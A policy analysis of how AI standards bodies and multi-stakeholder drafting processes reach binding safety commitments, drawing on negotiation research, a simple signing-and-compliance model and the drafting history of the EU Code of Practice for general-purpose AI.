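# Drafting tasks, chairs and written agreements: when AI standards bodies reach binding commitments

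## Standards bodies, binding commitments and the three design choices

Rules for AI safety come from legislatures and from meetings where companies, governments, researchers and civil society groups write a text together. Some of these texts have legal consequences, but many are only promises. The same companies often sign both kinds. In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among seven companies that made safety promises to the White House, with no penalty for breaking them. In 2025, all five signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers duties enforceable by fines under the EU AI Act. So the character of the companies cannot fully explain why only some of these texts are binding.

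Three features of the drafting might explain more about when AI standards bodies reach binding commitments: how specific the drafters' task is, who chairs the talks, and how precise the finished text is. A simpler explanation is that a text binds when a law backs it, and the drafting makes little difference. Deciding between these explanations requires separating several things that people don't usually distinguish when they talk about "standards" and "commitments".

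### What a standard is and who writes one

A standard is an agreed way of doing something. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which makes a legal argument for governing AI mainly through private standards, distinguishes two kinds. Technical standards specify such things as the shape of a connector or the steps of a safety test, while management standards specify how an organisation handles risk. The main management standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001. According to the International Chamber of Commerce's *AI governance and standards* (2025), a firm that adopts it must show that it can evaluate and reduce risks, and independent auditors can check this. No firm has to adopt a standard merely because it exists.

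In legal writing, a "standard" is an open-ended test, such as reasonableness, that a judge applies after the event, while a "rule" is something like a speed limit. Mueller and Yoo point out that people who write AI standards are usually trying to produce what a lawyer would call rules. They do not always succeed. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023) describes, for example, a European project to list the characteristics of trustworthy AI, with only "example metrics" for measuring them.

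The oldest and most formal bodies are made up of national members. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) each have one member per country. Their joint committee has published dozens of AI standards since 2017, most of them on management and terminology. In May 2023 the European Commission asked their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, for standards to support the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems.

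The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which wrote many of the internet's core protocols, has no formal membership; anyone can join its mailing lists or come to its three meetings a year. Participants can also leave, as Tim Berners-Lee and several browser developers did in the mid-1990s when they lost patience with the IETF's pace and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo treat such departures as healthy competition between venues. But departures also threaten efforts to get reluctant companies to accept a safety rule, since a company that dislikes the draft can send its engineers to a standards body it finds more favorable.

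Industry groups are narrower. The Frontier Model Forum is a small alliance of the companies that build the most advanced models, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity writes specifications for certifying where an image or recording came from. Governments and international organisations also convene panels. In July 2026 the United Nations launched an AI for Good Global Commission of more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission cannot make rules and that critics wrote an open letter about the absence of civil society and academics.

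Whether such a commission counts as multi-stakeholder depends on the definition. Mueller and Yoo require only that two or more classes of actor share authority, so a group of ministers and chief executives would qualify. A stricter definition, which is more useful for safety rules, requires that companies, public bodies, researchers and civil society all take part in writing the text. Formal openness does not guarantee that they will. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists barriers such as membership fees, unpublished drafts and finished standards that cost hundreds of pounds to read, and adds that people with the right technical knowledge usually already work in industry.

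### Consensus, votes and appointed drafters

The current ISO/IEC *Directives* (2026) define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Unanimity is not required. An objector has a right to be heard, and the committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but they do not have to succeed. They also decide whether the objector represents an interest important enough to count. The chair therefore has considerable power despite having no vote, though the losing side can appeal.

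Once a draft has passed through consensus, it goes to all national members for a 12-week ballot. Two-thirds of the votes from countries that participate actively in the committee must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. Abstentions do not count, nor do votes against without technical reasons. The quarter limit is often harder to meet. If only active members vote, a draft with 17 votes for and seven against meets the two-thirds test but still fails. If the committee makes technical changes after a successful ballot, members normally vote again on the new text under the same thresholds.

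IETF participants distrust even this much counting. Resnick (2014), in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, quotes the IETF's old slogan, which rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". He writes in two section headings that a hundred people for and five against might not be rough consensus, and that five for and a hundred against might be. Rough consensus depends on whether the group has dealt with the objection, however many people hold it. Resnick also complained that much of what the IETF did had become hard to distinguish from voting.

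Another procedure is drafting by appointed experts. A public authority picks the writers, who invite comments and decide what to do with them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology held several rounds of open calls for its AI Risk Management Framework but kept control of the drafting, and independent experts wrote the EU's general-purpose code. Under this method, objectors can complain but cannot hold up the text. However, it is unclear whether companies accept the finished draft until they sign or refuse. Expert drafting may look more attractive as consensus gets harder to reach. Philippe Metzger, the IEC's secretary-general, told Stokel-Walker that in a more fragmented world "it's much more difficult to reach consensus".

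### Three grades of bindingness

The least binding commitment is the bare promise, a public statement of what a company will do that no law requires it to make. A company that breaks the promise suffers, at most, damage to its reputation.

Above that is a large middle category of texts that have no legal force of their own but gain some from another source. The clearest example is a contract in which a government or large customer includes a standard in its purchasing terms, so that a supplier who ignores the standard is in breach. Courts may also treat a standard as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can use deception law against a company whose promises mislead consumers about its own conduct, even if no statute required the company to promise anything. But a promise has to be definite enough to turn out false, which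 gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague ones.

The EU's version of the middle grade is the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write a harmonised standard at the Commission's request, and once the EU has officially recognised it, regulators presume that a firm following it complies with the parts of the law it covers. A firm can ignore the standard without breaking the law, but it then has to demonstrate compliance some other way. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a company whose product met the standards could still be liable if the product later turned out to discriminate.

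At the top, the law itself requires the conduct and sets a penalty. One example is the US federal standard for children's car seats, which runs to more than 18,000 words and even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the dummies' clothes, between 71 and 82 °C. Legislators or regulators sometimes achieve the same result by referring to existing standards. The US workplace safety agency often refers in its regulations to standards that a private body wrote, which can turn a voluntary document into a legal duty.

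The grade therefore depends on both the text and the surrounding law, so the same text can have different grades in different places. The International Chamber of Commerce notes that an ISO standard stays voluntary in the EU unless the European bodies adopt it. A text's grade can also rise without any change to its wording, and any theory that attributes the grade to drafting has trouble explaining this.

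### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists and international lawyers worked on a similar problem a generation ago, with treaties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, break the idea of "hard" law into three dimensions. Obligation means that a rule legally binds the actor. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret and apply the rule, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each is a matter of degree, and each can vary without the others. A selection of their examples, which they code simply as high or low:

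| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Original European competition rules | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on ozone (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Technical standards; Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Low | High | Low |

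Technical standards, which are precise but not binding, sit in the bottom row. The Vienna Convention, by contrast, created real treaty obligations, but most were general and encouraged action more than they required it. Two years later the same governments added precise, elaborate rules in the Montreal Protocol. These ozone agreements are a useful precedent because the obligations were binding before they were precise, whereas people usually hope that voluntary AI commitments will become precise first and binding later.

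Vague rules can still be effective, as the competition rules show. The Treaty of Rome banned agreements that distort competition without listing them all, and European courts and regulators developed that ban into detailed law over the years. Abbott and colleagues observe that where no such authority exists, the people a vague norm is supposed to govern mostly end up interpreting it themselves. The same applies to a vague AI safety promise with no regulator behind it. Abbott and colleagues add that vague drafting is generally deliberate, and they cite State Department guidance that very general undertakings without criteria for performance often indicate an intention not to be bound.

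Abbott and colleagues' scheme gives two reasons not to make too much of precision. In ranking their examples, they give the most weight to obligation, then delegation, then precision. They also warn that a more precise rule does not always constrain more. Drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour may slow down for a sign that says "drive slowly" but not for a 55 limit. Abbott and colleagues define legalisation by the traits of rules, leaving out whether anyone obeys them. That omission is worth copying, because a definition that included compliance could not be used to test whether legal form causes compliance.

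### Judging the design before the outcome

The same discipline must apply to the three design choices. If observers call a chair capable because the talks succeeded, the chair's ability cannot explain the success. Each choice needs criteria that an outsider could apply on the day work starts or, for the text, on the day of signature.

A group's mandate shows how specific its drafting task is. It should state what the group must produce, on which questions, for whom and by when. ISO/IEC require each committee to adopt a scope "precisely defining the limits of the work", and a new project needs target dates and at least four or five countries willing to supply experts. The UN's AI commission, by contrast, has the broad aims of expanding access, building trust and narrowing digital divides. A fair test is whether two strangers who read only the mandate would agree on whether a given draft fulfils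 it. One complication is that specific tasks and legal backing will tend to occur together, because a legislature that has already passed a law can give drafters a much narrower task.

A chair is harder to assess, and the official criteria help only partly. ISO/IEC want chairs who "lead and inspire" experts towards consensus, which nobody can verify in advance. Their other requirements can be checked beforehand, and four properties seem to cover most of what matters: independence, expertise, control of the draft, and time. Independence depends on who pays the chair and whether the chair also speaks for a party. An ISO chair may not also be a national delegate in the same committee. Expertise is visible in a career, but in AI it often comes from the companies under discussion, which weakens independence. Control of the draft varies between bodies. ISO chairs judge consensus while the secretariat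 and a project leader produce the drafts, whereas the chairs of the EU's general-purpose AI code also wrote the text. An ISO chair can serve up to nine years, while a chair with a few months and another full-time job is more constrained, however capable.

Precision can be scored from the text alone, using Abbott and colleagues' scale. The scale runs from rules that leave only narrow questions of interpretation, through rules that allow broad discretion, to wording under which nobody could determine whether conduct complies. The score has to exclude legal status, because replacing "should" with "shall" changes the obligation but not the precision.

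### One clause in three rewrites

An invented clause, typical of voluntary safety texts, shows what moving up that scale involves:

> Developers will take appropriate steps to assess serious risks from their most advanced models.

No company could clearly break this. "Developers" might mean anyone, and "appropriate" leaves each company to judge itself. The first rewrite names the actor and the action:

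> Each company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations will test whether the model can help a user without specialist training attack a power grid or make a biological weapon.

An outsider can now tell whom the clause covers and roughly what they must do, but a company could run the tests a year after release. The second rewrite adds a deadline:

> The company will complete these tests at least 30 days before it first gives anyone outside the company access to the model, and will repeat them every six months while the model remains available.

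What is still missing is any way for others to find out. The third rewrite supplies the evidence and says what counts as a breach:

> At least 14 days before that first access, the company will send a named independent evaluator a report containing the test methods, the full results and the name of the executive who approved the release. Giving access before sending this report is a breach.

The finished clause is near the top of the precision scale and now involves a little delegation, since an evaluator receives the report. It has gained no obligation, because it is still only a promise if companies sign it at a summit. It also still isn't strict, because it doesn't specify what must follow a bad result. A company could find that its model is dangerous, report this on time and release the model anyway. Abbott and colleagues separate the content of a rule from its legal form for this kind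 of reason.

The detail also has drawbacks. A company could train just below the computing threshold, and better training methods may make smaller models equally dangerous within a year or two. Mueller and Yoo concede that detailed specifications generally give clearer guidance but go out of date faster. Someone therefore needs the authority to revise the threshold, and in a purely voluntary text that usually means asking the signatories again.

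## What research on negotiation predicts

One person can write a precise safety clause in an afternoon, but getting rival companies, regulators and campaigners to accept it is a bargaining problem. Researchers have studied such problems for decades, mostly in laboratories, diplomatic conferences and US federal agencies. Almost none of their work concerns AI, but it yields predictions about drafting tasks, chairs and written agreements. Some of these predictions suggest that careful drafting matters less than the people who run standards bodies might hope.

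### Specific goals and group tasks

The best-known argument for a specific mandate comes from goal-setting theory. The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who developed the theory, hold that people with a specific, difficult goal perform better than people who are only told to do their best. *Goal Setting in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations* (Hossiep, Harnack and Bürkner, 2020) cites a 1987 meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that put the effect on task performance at *d* = 0.44. This means the two groups' average scores differed by 0.44 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. The average person with such a goal therefore outperforms about two-thirds of the people without one.

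Specific, difficult goals help individuals less on complex tasks, such as writing a safety standard, because extra effort does little for someone who hasn't yet worked out a method. But when Kleingeld, van Mierlo and Arends (2011) pooled 23 effect sizes for groups in *The effect of goal setting on group performance*, they found that groups with specific, difficult goals did much better than groups with vague ones (*d* = 0.80). To their surprise, task complexity made no detectable difference.

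However, most of these groups were teams whose members wanted the same thing. Members of a standards committee also have goals from their employers, which may conflict. Kleingeld and colleagues found that interdependent groups did far worse when members had goals for their own performance (*d* = −1.75), but better when members had goals for contributing to the group's result (*d* = 1.20). These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only six and four effect sizes, respectively, but the difference in direction is hard to dismiss.

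Van Mierlo and Kleingeld (2010), in *Goals, Strategies, and Group Performance*, found something similar in two tower-building experiments. Groups whose members had individual goals cooperated little and performed badly, while groups with only a vague goal unexpectedly cooperated and performed well. Part of their explanation is that a hard numerical target can push a group under time pressure into taking risks. A drafting group with a fixed deadline could similarly take the risk of publishing a text with gaps. *Goals Gone Wild* (2009) argues more broadly that the specificity and difficulty that make goals motivating often cause them to backfire.

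Experiments on bargaining are even less favourable. A 2002 meta-analysis found that negotiators with goals got better outcomes than those without (*d* = 0.62), but the underlying studies rarely separated specific goals from difficult ones. Hossiep and colleagues later coded the two separately across 32 studies of two-party negotiation. Difficult goals helped individuals get more for themselves but had no reliable effect on the two sides' joint gains. Specific goals had no significant effect on individual or joint gains. These estimates are imprecise. The estimated effect of a specific goal on joint gains was 0.24, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.76, so a moderate benefit remains possible. The analysis also left out negotiations among groups, which is how standards bodies negotiate.

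Joint gains did rise with how much the two sides could win by cooperating, for example by each giving way on the issues it cared about less. For every extra percentage point of the total payoff that depended on such trades, negotiators captured about 0.57 points more of the available gains. Nearly all the data came from two laboratory scenarios, but the finding is plausible. If it also holds in standards bodies, a mandate's effect will depend partly on whether it includes issues the parties can trade.

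This research supports the claim that a specific task helps a group finish its work if the members want it finished, but it gives little reason to think that such a task will make a company accept an obligation it dislikes. The policy analyst Nanjira Sambuli writes in the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021) that multi-stakeholder bodies have often worked well with narrow objectives in technical standard-setting, and that broader questions of ethics and rights bring in clashing ideologies. This fits the theory, but participants also often disagree least about narrow technical questions, and might have settled them under a looser mandate too.

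### What a chair controls

Governments routinely let one person run their negotiations, even though they guard their authority closely. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, attributes this to the problems that tend to arise in talks without a chair.

One danger is that the group never settles on an agenda. Suppose a company, a regulator and a campaign group must choose by majority vote between incident reporting, outside audits and licences. The company ranks them in that order. The regulator prefers audits, then licences, then reporting. The campaign group, which distrusts auditors paid by companies, prefers licences, then reporting, then audits. Reporting beats audits by two votes to one, audits beat licences, and licences beat reporting, so whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. A chair can end this by fixing the order of the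 votes, but the order determines the winner. If the first vote is between reporting and audits, reporting wins and then loses to licences. If the first vote is between audits and licences, audits win and then lose to reporting.

Another danger is that negotiators hide how far they would go. A company that could accept an audit every six months has good reason to demand one every two years, since admitting its limit invites the others to push it there. If everyone does this, talks can collapse even though a deal acceptable to all exists. Chairs can help because negotiators will tell them in private about limits they hide from each other. The chair can then look for terms within everyone's limits, which Tallberg calls brokerage. The chair also speaks for the group to outsiders.

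These jobs bring power. A chair knows the parties' real positions and usually has a secretariat whose staff know the subject and the rules of procedure better than most delegates. The chair also decides when and in what format the parties meet, the order in which they take up the issues, who speaks, and what goes into the meeting summary.

A chair uses most of these powers at once when working from a single negotiating text. The chair writes a draft, asks everyone what is wrong with it, and revises it, so the parties don't each bring and defend their own. They only have to criticise, and nobody has to make a visible concession until the draft is close to final.

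The standard example is Camp David, where President Jimmy Carter hosted Egypt's Anwar Sadat and Israel's Menachem Begin for 13 days in September 1978. The two leaders got on badly, so the Americans wrote a draft, carried it between the delegations, and revised it more than 20 times. The talks ended with two agreements. One set out a timetable for Israel's withdrawal from Sinai and led to a peace treaty the following year. The other, on Palestinian self-government, left the central questions open and led to very little. The chair and the method were the same for both, so they can't explain the difference. Carter could also offer both countries American aid, which the chair of a standards committee cannot.

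Tallberg expects chairs to help the parties reach a deal and, among the deals available, to steer towards the one they like best. How far they can do so depends on the decision rule, because majority voting makes more deals possible than consensus does. It also depends on who the chair is. Parties that elect one of their own members tend to protect themselves by choosing someone with moderate or weak views, setting time limits, or appointing co-chairs who can watch each other. An official of an international organisation is more likely to favour the organisation's ideals, and therefore the most ambitious parties. Independent experts whom a regulator appoints to draft an AI code are probably more like such officials than like elected delegates. If so, their drafts should be somewhat stricter than the typical company would like.

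The 2006 article is purely theoretical. Tallberg's *The Power of the Presidency* (2004) supports the theory with only two case studies of European Union negotiations, one under a German chair and one under a French chair. Tallberg also sets out a rival view, that chairs get results because people regard them as legitimate, and that they lose this influence once they look partisan. Walker and Biedenkopf reach a similar conclusion about climate talks in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?* (2020), where they argue that negotiators let a chair mediate only if they trust the chair to be competent and to act in everyone's interest. Appointed experts can write a draft without the companies' trust, but without it they may not learn what the companies would actually accept.

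### Why a precise text can lose signatures

Precise wording makes a breach easier to prove, which should make companies more likely to comply but also more reluctant to sign. A simple model with invented numbers shows how these two effects interact.

A firm has to decide whether to sign a text and then whether to comply with it. Complying costs *c*. If the firm breaches the text, there is a chance *p* that someone detects the breach and can prove it, in which case the firm loses *L* in fines, lawsuits or lost business. More precise wording raises *p*. After signing, the firm complies if *c* is less than its expected loss from a breach, *p* × *L*. Signing brings a benefit *B*, such as good publicity, and the firm signs if *B* is greater than the smaller of *c* and *p* × *L*.

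Let *c* = 8, *L* = 50 and *B* = 6. With a vague text, *p* might be 0.1, so the expected penalty is 5. This is less than both the cost of complying and the benefit of signing, so the firm signs and then breaks its promise. A precise text might raise *p* to 0.5 and the expected penalty to 25. The firm would then comply if it signed, but complying costs 8 and signing is worth only 6, so it refuses to sign.

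No intermediate wording solves this, because the firm stops signing once *p* reaches 0.12 but would comply only if *p* were above 0.16. A firm will both sign and comply only if *c* is less than *B* and less than *p* × *L*, and greater precision helps only with the second condition.

If *L* is zero, the expected penalty is zero however precise the text is. The firm signs because it loses nothing by signing, and it breaks the promise whenever keeping it costs anything. In practice, *L* is rarely exactly zero because of public embarrassment. But even with the precise text, the firm's loss from embarrassment would have to exceed 16 before it complied.

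A law can change the result by raising *L*. It can also make refusal less attractive, for example by subjecting firms that don't sign to closer inspection. If inspection would leave a firm worse off by 5, avoiding it becomes part of the benefit of signing, and *B* rises from 6 to 11.

| Text | *L* | *B* | Expected penalty | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 50 | 6 | 5 | Signs and breaks it |
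| Precise | 50 | 6 | 25 | Refuses |
| Precise | 0 | 6 | 0 | Signs and breaks it |
| Vague | 50 | 11 | 5 | Signs and breaks it |
| Precise | 50 | 11 | 25 | Signs and complies |

In this example, the firm signs and complies only when the text is precise and the law provides both a penalty and a reason to sign, so neither the drafting nor the law is enough alone. A large customer's purchasing terms could, in principle, provide the same penalty and reason to sign.

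In the model, companies calculate whether to keep a commitment. Some scholars of international law hold that governments usually breach treaties because the terms are ambiguous or they lack the capacity to comply, not because of such a calculation. If AI companies are similar, a clearer text should improve compliance even without a penalty, because staff would know what the company had promised. The cases can help decide between these views only where the company had to give something up to keep its promise.

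### High compliance with shallow commitments

The model also holds *c* fixed, whereas companies often help to write the text. A company that can't keep a text vague may try to make it less demanding instead. If *c* falls from 8 to 1 and nothing else changes, the firm that refused the precise text will sign it and comply. Compliance would then be perfect, even though the text had changed very little about what companies do.

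Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, argued that governments often comply because they write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. Other scholars had observed that governments generally comply with their international commitments despite little enforcement, and had concluded that enforcement was not very important. Downs and colleagues largely accepted the observation, but argued that easy treaties need little enforcement, so their success doesn't show that a demanding treaty could manage without it.

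Compliance rates can mislead even if nobody waters down the text, because firms choose whether to sign. Suppose five firms have compliance costs of 0, 2, 5.5, 8 and 12, with *L* still at 50 and *B* at 6. All five sign the vague text, but only the first two comply, a rate of 40 per cent. Only the first three sign the precise text, and all of them comply. The compliance rate rises to 100 per cent, but only one more firm complies, and the two firms that would have had to change most don't sign.

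A count of kept promises therefore needs a baseline. For an AI safety commitment, the baseline is what each company was already doing before it signed and what it would probably have done without signing. The second part is often guesswork, especially because companies may adopt a safety practice for commercial reasons.

### Negotiated rulemaking in US agencies

When a US federal agency makes a regulation, it usually drafts the text itself, invites public comments and issues a final version, which opponents may challenge in court. In negotiated rulemaking, it first brings the affected groups together to agree on a draft. *Reg Neg Redux* (2014) traces the modern idea to a 1979 essay by Peter Schuck on the shortcomings of adversarial rulemaking. Congress endorsed the procedure in 1990 and made the legislation permanent in 1996.

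Its best-known advocate was the lawyer Philip Harter, whose design addressed several problems that bargaining theorists describe. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) recounts that he wanted an impartial mediator and a requirement that all participants consent to any result, unless they agreed on a different decision rule. He also wanted the agency's negotiator to explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed. Participants would then compare a deal with a likely regulation, which is much less comfortable for a company than no regulation. The committee's agreement has no legal force of its own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Negotiated Rulemaking*, it does not bind even the agency, which must still publish the proposal for comment.

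Supporters of negotiated rulemaking expected faster rules and fewer lawsuits. A government review credited it with saving the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) up to 18 months compared with ordinary rulemaking. A lawyer at the Federal Communications Commission praised the time it saved, although his agency had completed only one negotiated rule by then.

Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked these claims against the record. By the end of 1996, agencies had announced 67 negotiated rulemakings. They had abandoned 13 before consensus developed, 19 were still pending, and 35 had produced final rules. Those 35 were 0.07 per cent of all federal final rules issued from 1983 to 1996. He found no clear time savings. Opponents had challenged six of the EPA's 12 negotiated rules in court, a higher rate than for EPA rules overall. Coglianese suggested that formal negotiation can create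 new disputes, such as over who gets a seat on the committee.

Government Executive's *Study* (1998), a news report on this research, presented it as showing the opposite of what the supporters claimed. But it quotes Coglianese as claiming only that negotiated rulemaking "has not proven itself superior" to the usual procedure. This milder claim is easier to defend, because six challenges to 12 EPA rules would be compatible with a true rate from about 21 to 79 per cent even if the rules were a random sample. They weren't, since the agency chose which rules to negotiate. A high rate of lawsuits would not be the procedure's fault if the agency chose the most contentious rules, but would look worse if it chose those most likely to produce agreement.

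Harter replied that the study had measured both time and litigation badly, and that negotiation produced better rules. Coglianese (2001), in *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking*, answered that Harter had no credible evidence that the rules were better. The Congressional Research Service concluded that studies of negotiated rulemaking have reached conflicting findings on its effects on speed and lawsuits.

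Participants generally liked negotiated rulemaking, but their approval is weak evidence that it worked better than ordinary rulemaking. *Assessing Consensus* describes interviews by Cornelius Kerwin and Laura Langbein in which 85 per cent of participants in negotiated EPA rulemakings said that the benefits to them at least equalled the costs, compared with 76 per cent in ordinary EPA rulemakings. The difference was not statistically significant. In the first round of interviews, environmental groups were markedly less satisfied with the negotiations than other participants were.

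This record helps isolate the effect of negotiation because negotiated and ordinary rules had the same legal backing: both became binding when the agency issued them. Researchers did not agree on whether negotiation affected speed or lawsuits. But an agency was ready to act in every case, so the record can't show whether a good process could produce binding commitments without that backing.

### Predictions for the AI cases

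If the findings on groups carry over to standards bodies, those with a narrow product and a deadline should finish more reliably than those with broad aims. The task alone would not be enough to get companies to accept burdensome terms. If a body with a detailed mandate still overruns by years, that would suggest its members have put their own goals ahead of the group's.

Chairs who write a single text and hear from companies in private should be able to finish where committees with competing drafts get stuck. Their drafts are likely to lean towards their own views, especially if they don't need consensus. They will probably have less influence when companies decide whether to sign, because they have little control over penalties or what happens to companies that refuse.

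The model predicts that if breaking a promise has no consequences, more precise wording won't change how companies act where compliance is a burden. If there are consequences, more precise wording should lead some companies to refuse to sign, unless refusing would also hurt them. The best evidence against the model would be a precise, voluntary promise that companies kept for years despite a real burden. There would have to be no law in prospect, because companies may comply early with a law they expect.

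The explanation that legal backing matters most is easiest to test where a law takes effect and the wording of the text stays the same. If companies then change their behaviour, the drafting can't be the cause. If they don't because nobody can tell what the text requires, legal backing was not enough on its own.

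## How the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI was drafted

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a good first test of these predictions, because its drafters published three versions before the final text and sometimes noted who had asked for a change. General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. The code describes how the companies that provide them can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all of these companies, while the chapter on safety and security concerns only the few whose models carry "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models on the market.

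### What Article 56 asked for

According to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, legislators added the rules on general-purpose models to the AI Act "at the last minute" and left much of their content to later documents. Article 53 requires every provider to document its models, inform the firms that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models with adequate cybersecurity.

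Article 56 made the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, responsible for organising a code. The code had to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and some specific issues, including which systemic risks exist at EU level and how companies should assess and manage them. It was also meant to contain clear objectives, commitments or measures and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators (KPIs), measurable signs that a company has done what it promised. The deadline was 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, when the duties began to apply, the Commission could write common rules itself.

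Article 56 is a specific mandate by the standard of most multi-stakeholder bodies. The legislators fixed the product, the audience and the date, and two readers would agree that a code without incident reporting fails, or that a code delivered in 2027 is late. But the legislators left the drafters some of the hardest questions, including whether discrimination is a systemic risk and whether anyone outside the company has to test a model before release.

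Philip Harter wanted US agencies to tell negotiators what would happen if the talks failed, and Article 56 did something similar. A company that disliked the draft could not escape regulation by blocking it, because the duties would apply anyway and the Commission might then spell them out alone. Article 56 did not indicate how strict the Commission's rules would be, so companies could not easily tell whether a failed code would leave them better or worse off.

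The AI Office also kept one contested item, the template for the training-data summary, for itself and wrote it separately. The *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), the form on which participants commented, stated that it did not cover the summary duty.

### Nine months of drafting

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and ran a public consultation that closed in September with 427 submissions. On 30 September, nearly 1,000 participants joined an online opening meeting. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an official description of the process, the participants included model providers, firms that build on the models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. Public bodies from other countries attended as observers.

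The participants joined four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how companies should govern it internally.

In each round, the chairs published a draft and participants had two to four weeks to comment in writing. The form for the first draft asked them to rate each measure. Participants could also attend online meetings of their working group, where the chairs took questions and ran polls. MediaLaws reports that each group had about 300 members and that only ten people, selected beforehand, could speak at a meeting. Model providers had separate workshops with the chairs, who also met representatives of the member states and the European Parliament.

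The first draft came out on 14 November 2024 and drew 354 written submissions. Comments closed on 28 November and the second draft appeared on 19 December, so the chairs had three weeks to read the submissions and rewrite the text. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they told participants not to treat an unchanged passage as settled, since they might not have had time to revise it yet.

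The drafting fell behind schedule after the second draft, which drew 336 submissions. The chairs had planned the third draft for the week of 17 February 2025 but published it on 11 March. The final text was due by 2 May and came out on 10 July, almost ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties began to apply. MediaLaws attributes the delay after March to the volume of criticism of the third draft.

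The code was finished ten weeks late, a modest delay for a text on which hundreds of organisations had views. This fits the prediction that bodies with a narrow product and a deadline usually finish. The deadline probably wasn't the only reason, since the drafters also did not have to wait for everyone to agree.

### The chairs held the pen

The AI Office appointed the chairs and vice-chairs from experts who had put themselves forward. It selected them for expertise, experience and independence, and sought a balance of gender and geography. Independence included having no financial interests in the field.

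Nine people led the three safety groups and are named on the title page of the final chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*. Matthias Samwald, a professor in Austria who works on testing AI models, chaired the group on risk assessment, with Marta Ziosi and Alexander Zacherl as vice-chairs. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chaired the group on technical mitigation with Daniel Privitera and Nitarshan Rajkumar. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and now a fellow at Stanford, chaired the group on governance with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung. Zacherl and Rajkumar had both worked at the UK government's AI safety institute in its early days, so the team had some experience of how a public body evaluates frontier models.

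The chairs wrote every draft themselves and, like Carter at Camp David, worked from a single text. Participants were promised only, on the feedback form, that the final code should reflect the submissions "as far as possible". They had no vote, and a large group with a sustained objection could not hold up the text, though it might in an ISO committee.

The chairs could overrule any participant on any sentence, but they needed a text that the Commission would approve and that most of the leading companies, which could refuse to sign, would accept. The AI Office gave the chairs legal advice and would later judge, together with the member states, whether the code was adequate. In the second draft, the office inserted a box warning that the list of systemic risks might belong in its own guidelines, because "systemic risk" had to mean the same for companies that didn't sign.

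In a statement that appears with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the safety chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints", and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. They said they had written it assuming that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. The AI Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass that threshold within a few years. Rules designed for the largest developers could then apply to much smaller firms, so the chairs urged the Commission to raise the threshold or find another way to keep the scope narrow.

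Outsiders disagreed about whether having nine experts draft the code was a strength. In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025), the founder of an organisation that rates companies' safety frameworks, called the process highly expert-driven and thought this was key to its success, since few people understand how to manage the risks of frontier AI. MediaLaws objects to this reliance on experts, describing a top-down process in which hundreds of people joined working groups but none of them wrote anything. It adds that some of the chairs were neither EU citizens nor affiliated with EU institutions.

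### Outside evaluation and the list of risks

Two provisions show what the chairs did with this advice. One sets out when outsiders must evaluate a model before its release, and the other lists the systemic risks that every signatory must address.

| Text | Outside evaluation before release | Risks on the main list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | "Sufficient" expert testing, with no criteria for evaluators | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination |
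| Second draft, December 2024 | Only for some risks, with criteria for evaluators | Automated AI research becomes part of "loss of human oversight"; the rest stay |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Harder for companies to exempt themselves | Discrimination moves to a list of optional risks |
| Final text, July 2025 | Required, with two exemptions | Cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and manipulation |

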